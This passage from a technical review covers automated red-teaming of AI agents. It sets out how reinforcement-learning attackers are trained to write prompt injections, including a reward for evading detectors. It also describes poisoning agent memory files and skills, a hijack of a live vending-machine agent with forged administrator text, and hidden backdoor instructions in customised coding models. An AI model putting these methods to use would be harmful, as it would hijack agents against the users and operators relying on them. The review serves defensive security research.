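On 100 test cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 92% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. The comparison prompts succeeded at most 5% of the time on these models. Wen and colleagues claim at least 80% on every target, but their table shows lower rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. For GPT-5, they had to add GPT-5-mini as a training target. The injections read like normal language, and three of the four detectors tested missed them. With an added reward for evading detection, the attacker got past all four.

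When few injections succeed, the attacker copies the wording of those that did, its texts become more alike, and it stops finding new approaches. PISmith counters this with a bonus for higher entropy, a measure of variety that is low when the model nearly always chooses the same next token. The bonus grows as successes become rarer. It applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because a permanent bonus would push the attacker towards random text.

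PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful injections when the group's mean reward is below a threshold *τ*. With a maximum multiplier of 5, the rule is

multiplier = 1 + 4 × (*τ* − mean) / *τ*.

If *τ* were 0.5, one success in eight would get a multiplier of 4, which would raise its advantage from 2.65 to 10.6.

Yin, Geng and colleagues tested both additions on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model with extra training to resist injected instructions. With both additions, single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average across 13 sets of tasks that involve documents but no tools. The rate was 57% without the multiplier, 9% without the entropy bonus and 5% with neither, so the bonus mattered more. RL-Hammer reached 48% with the same attacker model and training data.

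Yin, Geng and colleagues trained PISmith on only the workspace suite of AgentDojo. Single attempts succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23% and 2% for the best fixed templates. These rates cover the whole benchmark, including the suite used for training, so they may overstate how well the attacker handles new tasks. Training on more varied data from the AgentDyn benchmark raised the success rate against GPT-5-nano to 52%.

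Both methods still need to succeed occasionally against the robust target. When a group contains no such success, PISmith has nothing to multiply, and RL-Hammer learns only how to beat the easy target.

### Rewarding failures that come close

An attacker can also learn from failures if some of them score higher than others. AutoInject, the method that Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, developed, asks GPT-4o-mini to compare each new text with the best one so far. Its reward is

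*R* = α × (attack succeeded) + β × (user's task completed) + γ × (preference).

The preference is the probability GPT-4o-mini assigns to the new text being more effective than the other. It varies from text to text even when every attack in the group has failed.

AutoInject learns only a suffix, which it adds to the AgentDojo template that states the attacker's goal directly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters generates the suffix. In the main experiments, this model trains separately on each scenario, with up to 260 attempts, so AutoInject resembles a search such as TAP more than a reusable attacker. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that develops suffixes in advance and reuses them on other tasks and models.

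On all 949 AgentDojo scenarios, AutoInject's success rate was 58.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best templates reached 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6% against the same models. Part of the gap is due to AutoInject's greater effort, since a template is a single text.

The two GPT agents also completed more of the users' tasks under attack than without it (90.2% compared with 80.4% for GPT-5-nano), while the Gemini agent completed fewer (41.8% compared with 48.5%). Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the second term in the reward, which depends on whether the user's task succeeds. They treat this term as optional, and an outside attacker would seldom know whether the task succeeded. Selection may also contribute to the gains, since a search with 260 attempts can keep a text from a run in which the agent happened to do well.

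The preference comes from GPT-4o-mini, which may misjudge a text's effect on the target, as TAP's evaluator often did. AutoInject adjusts the preference's weight during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes once they occur.

TrajRed, introduced in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), uses the agent's actions to measure how close an attack came to succeeding. The red team first writes a sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For example, the agent might have to find an address, open a confidential file and send it. An injection that gets the agent to open the file has made more progress than one that only gets it to look up the address, although both fail. TrajRed uses these differences as preferences to train the attacker to favour the kind of text that got further. Like VeriGrey, it needs the log of tool calls, but it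 measures progress towards the goal, not just new behaviour.

AdvAgent, an earlier black-box attacker for web agents, also learned from preferences, which Wen and colleagues say required several training stages. Zhu and Yang report a success rate of 77.1% for TrajRed on AgentDojo's Slack suite, one of the easier suites to attack, and 58.3% for the best automated method they compared it with. TrajRed also has no difference to learn from when an agent ignores an injection completely, because the agent then makes no progress along the path.

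### Working up to a strong target

Yin, Jin and colleagues keep the reward the same but change the target. They train one 4-billion-parameter attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, using PISmith at each stage. Before each new stage, they freeze the attacker and test it on the next target. If it never succeeds, they choose an easier target.

Training used the GitHub part of AgentDyn, and testing covered all 560 of the benchmark's scenarios. The final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra.

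| Training targets, in order | Tested on | Success per attempt | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

RL-Hammer also scored zero against both, so starting with an easy target is not enough. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini succeeded against that model, but almost none of its injections worked on Luna, so the second stage had the original problem again.

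The overall rates include scenarios of the kind used in training. Against Terra, the attacker succeeded in 29.2% of attempts on the GitHub part but only 7.9% on the shopping part. On AgentDojo, which it was not trained on, it succeeded in 10.4% of attempts and in 29.9% of scenarios within ten attempts. A fixed template and the untrained attacker both scored zero there, so the attacker had learned something that transfers beyond its training scenarios. The main comparisons are with templates and other trained attackers, so they don't show how well a search method would do with the same resources.

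### GPT-Red and self-play

In self-play, the attacker and its targets train at the same time, so each side faces increasingly capable opponents. OpenAI used this method for GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe in a preprint, *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), adds further figures. All the results are OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the company keeps the model private.

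The training loop has six steps:

1. The software picks a task, a defender model and a place where the attacker may write, such as an email or a search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal and limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original content at that place.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender through a special tool, reads the result and revises the text. When it is satisfied, it submits a final version.
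4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Such attacks earn nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. The software updates both models.

GPT-Red has grey-box access, although Wallace and colleagues describe it as black-box, because it sometimes receives the defender's full run and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The strong starting model and a range of older defenders probably gave GPT-Red some early successes to learn from.

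OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the IPI Arena, whose scenarios were not used in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. The human figure looks low, since people in the contest broke even Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios. The preprint refers to average success rates, so the 13% may be the success rate of individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios that people broke at least once.

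The tool also explains part of GPT-Red's lead. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red did better still, and training can explain only that further gain. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

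A second test targeted a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The successful attack included false information that made the message seem to come from an administrator. The test shows that an attack practised in simulation can work on a real product, although few outside attackers would have such an accurate copy to practise on.

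### Using the attacks to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, according to the preprint, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Wallace and colleagues sorted one set of attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model in the chat, so this figure does not measure the risk from planted web pages or emails. OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

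The preprint reports that GPT-Red's new planted-content attacks on GPT-5.6 in the copied arena had a success rate below 4%. Human attacks from the original contest all failed, but they were a fixed set written for older models. GPT-5.6's defence rate ranged from just over 50% to 89% on attacks, datasets and domains that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous cases lower such figures somewhat. Even so, these tests suggest a much higher failure rate than 0.05%.

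GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that ordinary capabilities didn't decline and that the model didn't refuse legitimate requests more often. Its figures don't separate the effect of having more attacks from that of having better ones.

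Yin, Jin and colleagues used a much smaller attacker and beat Terra in 45.0% of AgentDyn scenarios within ten attempts. They attacked Terra and Luna, not Sol, and used different scenarios, so both sets of results can be right. But OpenAI describes its training as applying to GPT-5.6 in general, and resistance to GPT-Red evidently did not protect every version against a different trained attacker.

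### Settling on one kind of attack

Rewarding an attacker for success encourages it to repeat whatever works. In 2024, OpenAI observed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that failed. RL-Hammer often learned to put the same few sentences before and after the attacker's goal, whatever the goal was. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester could then discard the attacker model and use those sentences as a template. Such an attacker may succeed in nearly every scenario while revealing only one weakness.

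Wen and colleagues added rewards for diversity, using four measures of how much the texts differed in wording or meaning. The scores went up, but often because the attacker had changed capital letters or put irrelevant text at the beginning while keeping the same underlying strategy.

Varying the defenders seems to work better. When OpenAI trained attackers against a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. The evidence that GPT-Red also produces varied attacks within a single scenario is weaker, because it rests on the researchers' own reading of examples.

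*Heads of Security* (2026) includes examples from two RL-Hammer attackers that trained against different defences. One wrote long injections that repeated the request, while the other wrote short ones claiming the agent already had permission. The examples cover only two goals, but they fit the idea that the target shapes the attacker's style.

### Transfer to new targets

Attackers trained against one model often fail against another. Wen and colleagues tested each of their attackers on models it had not trained against. The table shows success rates on the same 100 InjecAgent cases. Each attacker also trained against Llama-3.1-8B, and the GPT-5 attacker trained against GPT-5-mini as well.

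| Main training target | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

An attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded against it in 72 of the 100 cases. Attackers trained without GPT-5, including the one trained on GPT-5-mini, succeeded against it at most 1% of the time, so a team that had tried only those attackers could have concluded that GPT-5 was nearly immune.

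Yin, Jin and colleagues got better transfer after three-stage training. Without further training, the Terra attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 95.4% of AgentDyn scenarios against DeepSeek-v4-flash, 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and 21.8% against Gemini-3.6-flash. The untrained attacker almost never succeeded against any of these. Training on several robust targets may have produced more general strategies, but the two studies differ in attacker model, algorithm and benchmark, so the cause is uncertain.

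An attacker that transfers weakly to a new model can still be a starting point for further training. Yin, Jin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker on Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker also had a success rate of 73.9% on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, although Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to prompt injection.

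### What training costs

Training an attacker takes far more runs than a single search. With RL-Hammer's settings (310 training scenarios, eight injections each, 40 passes), training one attacker takes about 99,000 injections, each of which must run against at least two targets. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* used half as many passes, but it needed five high-end graphics processors and trained a separate attacker for every target it tested. AutoInject could need up to 247,000 runs to cover all of AgentDojo for one model, though it stops working on a scenario once it succeeds.

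Reusing the attacker spreads the work of training over more scenarios. Yin, Geng and colleagues report that PISmith made fewer total queries to the target than the search methods they tested, because it trained once on 100 examples and then attacked all 13 sets of tasks. A team that tests one agent on a few dozen scenarios won't reuse the attacker enough to make up for the training, and may have to train it again when the agent's model changes.

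## Which weaknesses each framework looks for

Most of the attackers described so far plant text in something the agent reads. Attackers can also reach an agent through its memory, tools, program code, other agents or the user's own requests, and a framework built for one of these routes can miss a serious weakness in another. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal assistant called ZeroClaw running on GPT-5.4. None of 30 attacks got the assistant to save a malicious rule in its main instructions file, but 14 of 30 got it to install a malicious add-on.

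### Where a weakness can sit

The most familiar place to look for weaknesses is the text an agent reads, which may contain an attacker's instructions. For example, a product review might tell a shopping agent to email the user's address to a stranger. AgentDojo tests for these indirect prompt injections and uses a program to check whether the agent took the harmful action.

An attack can outlast the task if the agent saves the attacker's instructions to memory. Many assistants save notes and standing rules and load them in later sessions. If an invoice contains an instruction to send all future payments to a new account, the agent might save that as a rule. AutoRedClaw checks the memory file for that rule afterwards.

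A tool can be harmful in itself, or its description can mislead the agent, which reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool. For example, a currency converter's description might contain an instruction to include the user's password in every request. In a related test, AutoRedClaw checks whether the agent has installed a malicious skill (a package of instructions and scripts) offered by the attacker.

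AgentFuzz looks for ordinary software flaws in the code around the model, such as a search tool that runs part of the user's text as code. It confirms these flaws with a harmless test command.

Agents that work in groups also act on one another's messages. A hijacked research agent might tell a payments agent that the manager has approved a transfer. Dreadnode's toolkit lists attacks on groups of agents, but the closest experiment to this scenario is in another paper. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserted harmful requests at 29 points in a six-agent system's work and had another model rate the replies.

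Finally, the user can be the attacker. A caller might ask a restaurant's booking agent for other guests' phone numbers. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates such requests automatically and uses a language model to check the agent's replies against a list of criteria.

### The OWASP Top 10 for agents

Security teams often organise their tests around the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list that the security community OWASP (2025) compiled with hundreds of experts. The list sorts risks by what goes wrong, not by where the weakness is, so the match in the table is only approximate. The descriptions of the last six entries follow a summary by Auth0, a company that sells login software.

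| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Where the weakness mostly sits |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden prompts redirect the agent | Text the agent reads, memory |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Tools, and any text that steers them |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended permissions | User's requests, program code |
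| ASI04 Supply chain | A component from an outside supplier is malicious or flawed | Tools and their descriptions |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that gives an attacker control | Program code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted data distorts later decisions | Memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or intercepts a message | Messages between agents |
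| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through a network of agents | Messages between agents |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent persuades a person to do something unsafe | The agent's replies |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised agent pursues harmful or hidden goals | No single place |

One attack can fall under several entries. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to compare two vendors' proposals, and one proposal's web page leads it to install a skill that steals login tokens. The attack is both a goal hijack and a supply-chain attack, and the theft leads to abuse of the user's identity. A product advertised as covering all ten entries may therefore run far fewer than ten kinds of test.

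### MUZZLE: choosing where to plant the text

AgentDojo's designers marked in advance the places where an attacker can write. On a real website, an attacker first has to work out which comment, profile or message the agent will notice. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, automate this choice for agents that browse the web. The operator supplies the agent, an ordinary task, any logins and the attacker's goals. MUZZLE then works in five steps:

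1. It runs the agent on the ordinary task and records the pages, clicks and messages to the model. It also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal openly, to learn which actions the goal requires.
2. A model picks out the page elements that the agent relied on and ranks them by how prominent they were and how easily an attacker could exploit them.
3. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the top-ranked element, runs the agent again and records its reasoning.
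4. Another model uses this record to write and revise an injection.
5. The agent repeats the whole task with the injection in place, and a judge model decides whether it adopted and completed the attacker's goal. After a failure, MUZZLE tries a new text or a different element.

MUZZLE's tests run in The Zoo, a simulated web whose applications share one network, as email, shops and social media do in real life, so an attack can start in one application and do harm in another. MUZZLE found three attacks of this kind and a phishing attack designed for agents. In total, it found 44 attacks across four applications and ten attacker goals, using three models and two agent programs. This total is a count, so it can't be compared with the success rates that other frameworks report.

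MUZZLE is grey-box because it reads the messages between the agent and its model during the search, though Syros and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box. They argue that an attacker could run a copy of the agent, monitor its traffic, and then plant the finished text from an ordinary user account. That is realistic for an agent that runs on the attacker's own computer, but less so for a cloud service, whose internal traffic an outsider normally can't intercept.

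### AutoRedClaw: building the whole scenario

AutoRedClaw targets assistants like OpenClaw, which keep their instructions and memories in files. One file holds operating instructions, and others hold long-term memory, a profile of the user, and the assistant's persona and limits. The assistant can also install skills. Li and colleagues treat these as five targets and test two stages of an attack on each:

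- In an "inject" case, the files are clean, and the test is whether a web page, email or document can get the assistant to save something malicious.
- In a "trigger" case, the malicious text is already in place, and the test is whether the assistant acts on it during a later task.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generates an ordinary task, an attacker's goal and the conditions that count as success. It then writes the files and web pages the task needs, including a small working imitation of a service such as email. This takes much less work than building complete applications by hand. The software records which harms, techniques and targets its cases already cover, and prompts the model to focus on the gaps.

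Each case then has to pass four checks. A program must be able to verify the success condition, the attack must be placed where the task will lead the assistant, and the success condition must be false before the assistant starts. Lastly, OpenClaw runs the case with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the case stays only if the attack succeeds. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger cases qualified, costing no more than $0.10 per success.

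Li and colleagues selected 330 cases for a fixed benchmark, RedClaw-Bench. The table gives averages over the models they tested. The two coding agents each ran with one model and faced attacks only on their instructions file and skills.

| Assistant | Attack success, inject | Attack success, trigger | User tasks completed in inject cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
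| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

SeClaw resisted attacks best but completed the fewest user tasks. The software around the model matters, since the first five assistants ran on largely the same models.

Results also depend on where the attack is made. Across the five assistants, the persona file was the easiest to poison (42.7% on average), while poisoned operating instructions were the most likely to cause harm later (50.9%). The benchmark also has 30 ordinary prompt injections, which try to hijack the assistant within a single session. These succeeded against Codex 23.3% of the time, so a test limited to them would have missed most of the weaknesses found by attacking its stored files.

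Li and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attack success rates of no more than 1% on AgentDojo, compared with 64.7% and 62.0% on RedClaw-Bench's inject cases. They conclude that AgentDojo is out of date for such agents. But AgentDojo includes every pairing of task and goal, however hard to attack, while RedClaw-Bench keeps only attacks that have already worked once, so its rates are bound to be higher and don't measure how often an attack would succeed in daily use. The low AgentDojo rates may also be due more to the attack texts than to the test bed, since AUTOPI's adaptive search succeeded in most of the AgentDojo scenarios it attacked, though against other models.

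Li and colleagues also tested the two stages separately and did not follow any single attack through both. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw failed 62.0% of the inject cases and 69.3% of the trigger cases. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 43% of attacks would succeed from start to finish, but the two sets contain different cases.

### Starting from a description of the agent

The framework of Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI needs only a basic description of the agent and access to its public interface. It covers seven kinds of risk: governance (such as pursuing a target in an unintended way), output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, manipulative or unsafe behaviour, and access control. For each kind, a generator writes 120 conversations of three to five turns in which the user is the attacker. In a privacy conversation, the user might begin by asking for help finding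 contact details and end by demanding every customer's email address.

GPT-4o then judges each conversation against five to seven yes-or-no criteria. The risk score is the percentage of criteria the agent violated, so violating three of six criteria gives a score of 50. A score of 50 doesn't mean that half the attacks succeeded. A finding counts for 10% more if a person has confirmed it.

Kumar and colleagues tested an agent that takes restaurant bookings and a group of agents that gives stock advice, each with four models. Both averaged 56.25 for governance. For privacy, the booking agent averaged 37.5 and the stock adviser 65. In one test, the booking agent deleted two days of reservations because the user called the deletion routine maintenance. A team could find a similar failure in its own product with very little preparation.

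The scores are less reliable. The framework checks only the agent's written replies, which can be false. When a user asked for customers' mobile numbers, the booking agent replied with +1234567890 and two similar numbers, attached to booking codes such as ABC123. The data looks invented, but the judge counted it as a leak. All 56 published scores are also multiples of five, which is unlikely for averages over 120 conversations and suggests rounding or a smaller sample. When one model crashed, Kumar and colleagues recorded its risk as zero.

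They conclude that an agent's architecture affects its risks more than the choice of model does. The evidence is weak, because the two systems differ in task, tools and software as well as the number of agents. The choice of model also made a large difference in some cases. The stock adviser scored 85 for unsafe behaviour with GPT-4.1-nano and between 30 and 35 with the other three models.

Kumar and colleagues call the red teaming fully automated, but people reviewed the generated conversations for realism and checked the high-risk findings. They also replaced any conversation that drew no worrying response from a well-guarded GPT-4 agent, which probably raised the scores.

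### PI-Hunter: finding injections that are already there

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) looks for instructions that someone may have already planted in the mailboxes, documents and websites an agent uses. It writes ordinary user requests, not injections, and these requests lead the agent to open many different sources and reveal what they contain.

PI-Hunter first lists the agent's tools and the sources they can reach. It then writes separate requests for each risky source, such as one to check the mailbox for recent messages. After each run, a model checks the log for signs of planted instructions, and PI-Hunter changes the requests, for example by asking for older messages or complete records. Once it finds planted instructions, it temporarily blocks that text or source so that the search moves on to others.

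He et al. measure PI-Hunter's recall, the share of planted injections it finds, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct. An attack success rate would not fit this test, because the attacker's text is fixed and the question is whether the tester finds it. They planted injections in AgentDojo and compared PI-Hunter with an agent that searched for them without PI-Hunter's procedure. With injection texts from AgentVigil and a target running Gemini 3.1 Pro, PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources and the other agent found 26%. PI-Hunter's precision was 80%.

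PI-Hunter's recall depends on the target, which has to fetch the text and reveal it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, it found only 48% of the sources, and 30% when the PIGuard filter was on. The drop could mean that the search did worse, or that PIGuard removed the text before the agent read it.

Many of PI-Hunter's test requests ask the agent to quote or list what it has read, and an agent can quote a planted instruction without obeying it. He and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the injections that PI-Hunter still finds as evidence that current defences are insufficient. The results show where dangerous text can enter, which a developer needs to know before deciding what to block. All the experiments use simulated environments, so PI-Hunter's performance on live data is unknown.

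### Backdoored instructions in coding models

Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people publish a customised model by writing instructions that its users normally can't see. A dishonest publisher can include a backdoor, an instruction that makes the model misbehave only under a certain condition. For example, a model that checks code for flaws might work normally but report that any code with a particular feature is safe. Like a poisoned memory, the instruction stays active in every conversation, but it comes from the publisher.

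*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, which generates such instructions automatically for testing. An attacker model writes a candidate and revises it based on whether the target model still does its normal work, whether the backdoor responds to its condition, and whether an automated review detects anything. The attack success rate is how often inputs that meet the condition produce the output the attacker wanted.

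Across four models, ARIA succeeded an average of 92.7% of the time at hiding flaws in code and 94.5% at putting a phishing link in code comments. It got the models to write code with a specific flaw 88.7% of the time for one flaw and 57.5% for another. A simpler, handwritten attack did better on the first task (97.2%) and equally well on the second (94.5%), so ARIA's advantage on those two is mainly that its instructions are harder to notice.

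Automated reviews often missed ARIA's backdoors, and the backdoored models did their normal work as well as before. A good benchmark score and a clean automated review are therefore not enough to justify trusting a customised model from an unknown publisher. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested models that write or check code but use no tools, so it is still unclear how well such backdoors would work in a coding agent.

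### The same model alone and inside an agent

Tools like garak and PyRIT were made mainly for testing models. Wicaksono and colleagues examined whether results from testing a model also apply to agents built on it, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. The prompt-rewriting method PAIR, with up to four rounds per request, then got the model to comply with 15 of the 38 (39.5%). GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and only the highest harm rating counted as a success.

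The agent in the study was a sales analyst for an online shop, made up of six cooperating agents that all ran on GPT-OSS-20B. Four questions from a user led to 29 calls to the model. Wicaksono and colleagues recorded what the model had in front of it at each call and added an attack to the end. They ran two experiments:

- They reused the 15 prompts that had worked on the model alone. On average, 57% succeeded when they arrived as a message from the user, 42% as a message from the model itself and 40% as the output of a tool.
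- They took 15 of the 23 requests that had failed on the model alone and ran PAIR again at each of the 29 calls, with up to five rounds. The average success rate was 46% at calls that involved tools and 37% at the others. The paper's "24% higher" is the relative difference between these rates, which are nine percentage points apart.

Wicaksono and colleagues conclude that some weaknesses exist only inside an agent. The second experiment doesn't establish this, because each request had one search of four rounds on the model alone but 29 searches of five rounds in the agent. Some of the requests might also have succeeded on the model alone with that many attempts. Chance clearly played a large part, since the success rate fell by 50% to 80% when the researchers sent successful prompts again in exactly the same context.

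The 57% in the first experiment has a similar problem. Wicaksono and colleagues chose the 15 prompts because each had worked once, and they don't report retesting them on the model alone. If the prompts were also unreliable on the model alone, the agent didn't cause part of the drop.

The finding that context affects success is better supported. Of the same 15 prompts, between 2 (13%) and 13 (87%) succeeded, depending on the call. Some of this spread must be chance, but probably not all of it. The paper's ranking of tools by risk is less convincing. It describes handing work to another agent as the riskiest operation, with success rates of up to 67%, but the lowest rate it quotes, 27%, is also for a handover.

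Wicaksono and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one small model, set to low reasoning effort, in one business application. The attacks also aimed only to produce harmful text, so the results don't show whether the agent would have taken a harmful action. The study suggests that users of garak or PyRIT can't replace a test of the agent with a scan of the model. Replaying the same prompts at several points in a recorded run would be an easy improvement, but finding harmful actions still requires running the tools and checking the results.

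### Different tests under the name "prompt injection"

Several of these frameworks test for "prompt injection", but they deliver different texts by different routes and count different things as success.

| Test | How the text reaches the agent | What the attacker wants | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | In a tool's output, at a place marked in advance | A harmful action | A program finds the result |
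| MUZZLE | In a page element that the software chooses | A leak, a harmful action or a blocked task | A judge model says the agent completed the goal |
| AutoRedClaw, inject | In a web page, email or file | A malicious rule or skill in the agent's storage | A program finds it there |
| AutoRedClaw, trigger | Already in the agent's storage | A harmful action | A program finds the result |
| Wicaksono and colleagues | Added directly to the model's input | Harmful text | A model gives the reply its highest harm rating |
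| PI-Hunter | Planted beforehand by the researchers | A harmful action, though the test doesn't depend on it | The tester finds the text and its source |

Li and colleagues record the delivery route, the attacker's goal and the technique separately for every case, because each can change while the others stay the same. For example, a web page can carry a request to leak a password or to delete a file, and either request can be disguised as an error message or as a step in the user's task. Their classification has nine kinds of harm and twelve techniques.

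Their results show that a single figure can mislead. Running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, NemoClaw, an assistant designed for security, failed an average of 48.7% of all inject cases but 83.3% of those that aimed to destroy data. A technique that relies on the agent trusting its own stored notes succeeded against OpenClaw in 19.0% of inject cases and 66.7% of trigger cases. Someone who reads that an agent "resists prompt injection" needs to know which routes, goals and techniques the test included.

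### Weaknesses with little automated testing

Far more automated tools test for attacks through text that the agent reads than for any other weakness. Poisoned tool descriptions and forged messages between agents get much less coverage. MUZZLE and PI-Hunter test neither, and Kumar and colleagues reached their group of agents only through its public interface. AutoRedClaw's malicious skills resemble poisoned tools, but Li and colleagues leave memory shared between agents to future work because it needs new connections and new success criteria. Specialised tools for these weaknesses may still exist, since Li and colleagues cite a defence specifically against poisoned tool descriptions.

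Cascading failures and rogue agents, the OWASP entries ASI08 and ASI10, are also hard to test, because they can develop over many tasks and sessions, while most automated tests end after one task. A tester would have to let a group of agents run for a long time and then work out which early event caused the later harm.

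## What an attack success rate measures

Most of the results so far are attack success rates, but researchers calculate them differently. The denominator may be the number of scenarios or the number of attempts, the attacker may get one try or hundreds, and the judge may be a program or a language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when comparing two such rates is meaningful.

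### What the number estimates

A success rate describes one particular set of runs. People usually draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that one agent is safer than another. For that purpose, the rate has to serve as an estimate of a probability, namely how likely a certain kind of attack is to succeed. The probability has a definite value only once the tester has fixed a threat model, which for Chouldechova and colleagues has three parts:

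- the success criteria, which state exactly what behaviour counts as a success;
- the range of goals an attacker might have, and how common each one is;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker can see, change and spend.

The tester also has to decide how several attempts at one goal combine into a single result.

Two attack success rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. They draw an analogy to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. If the 65% refers to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the figures don't show that the new drug is better, no matter how many patients took part.

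The examples are all jailbreaks of chat models. The two conditions and the arithmetic for repeated attempts and judge errors also apply to agents. The specific figures don't carry over, because they come from old models that only had to write forbidden text. Some of the attacks also changed the model's sampling settings, which someone who plants text in an email can't do. For agents, the conditions also include details such as where the planted text appears, which tools the agent has and which defences are active.

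Changing the test conditions can change how models rank. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapts. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, at about 8%. More turns alone should not lower the rate, because an attacker could always stop after one message, so the two tests probably also differed in their prompts or attack strategies.

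### Several rates from one set of runs

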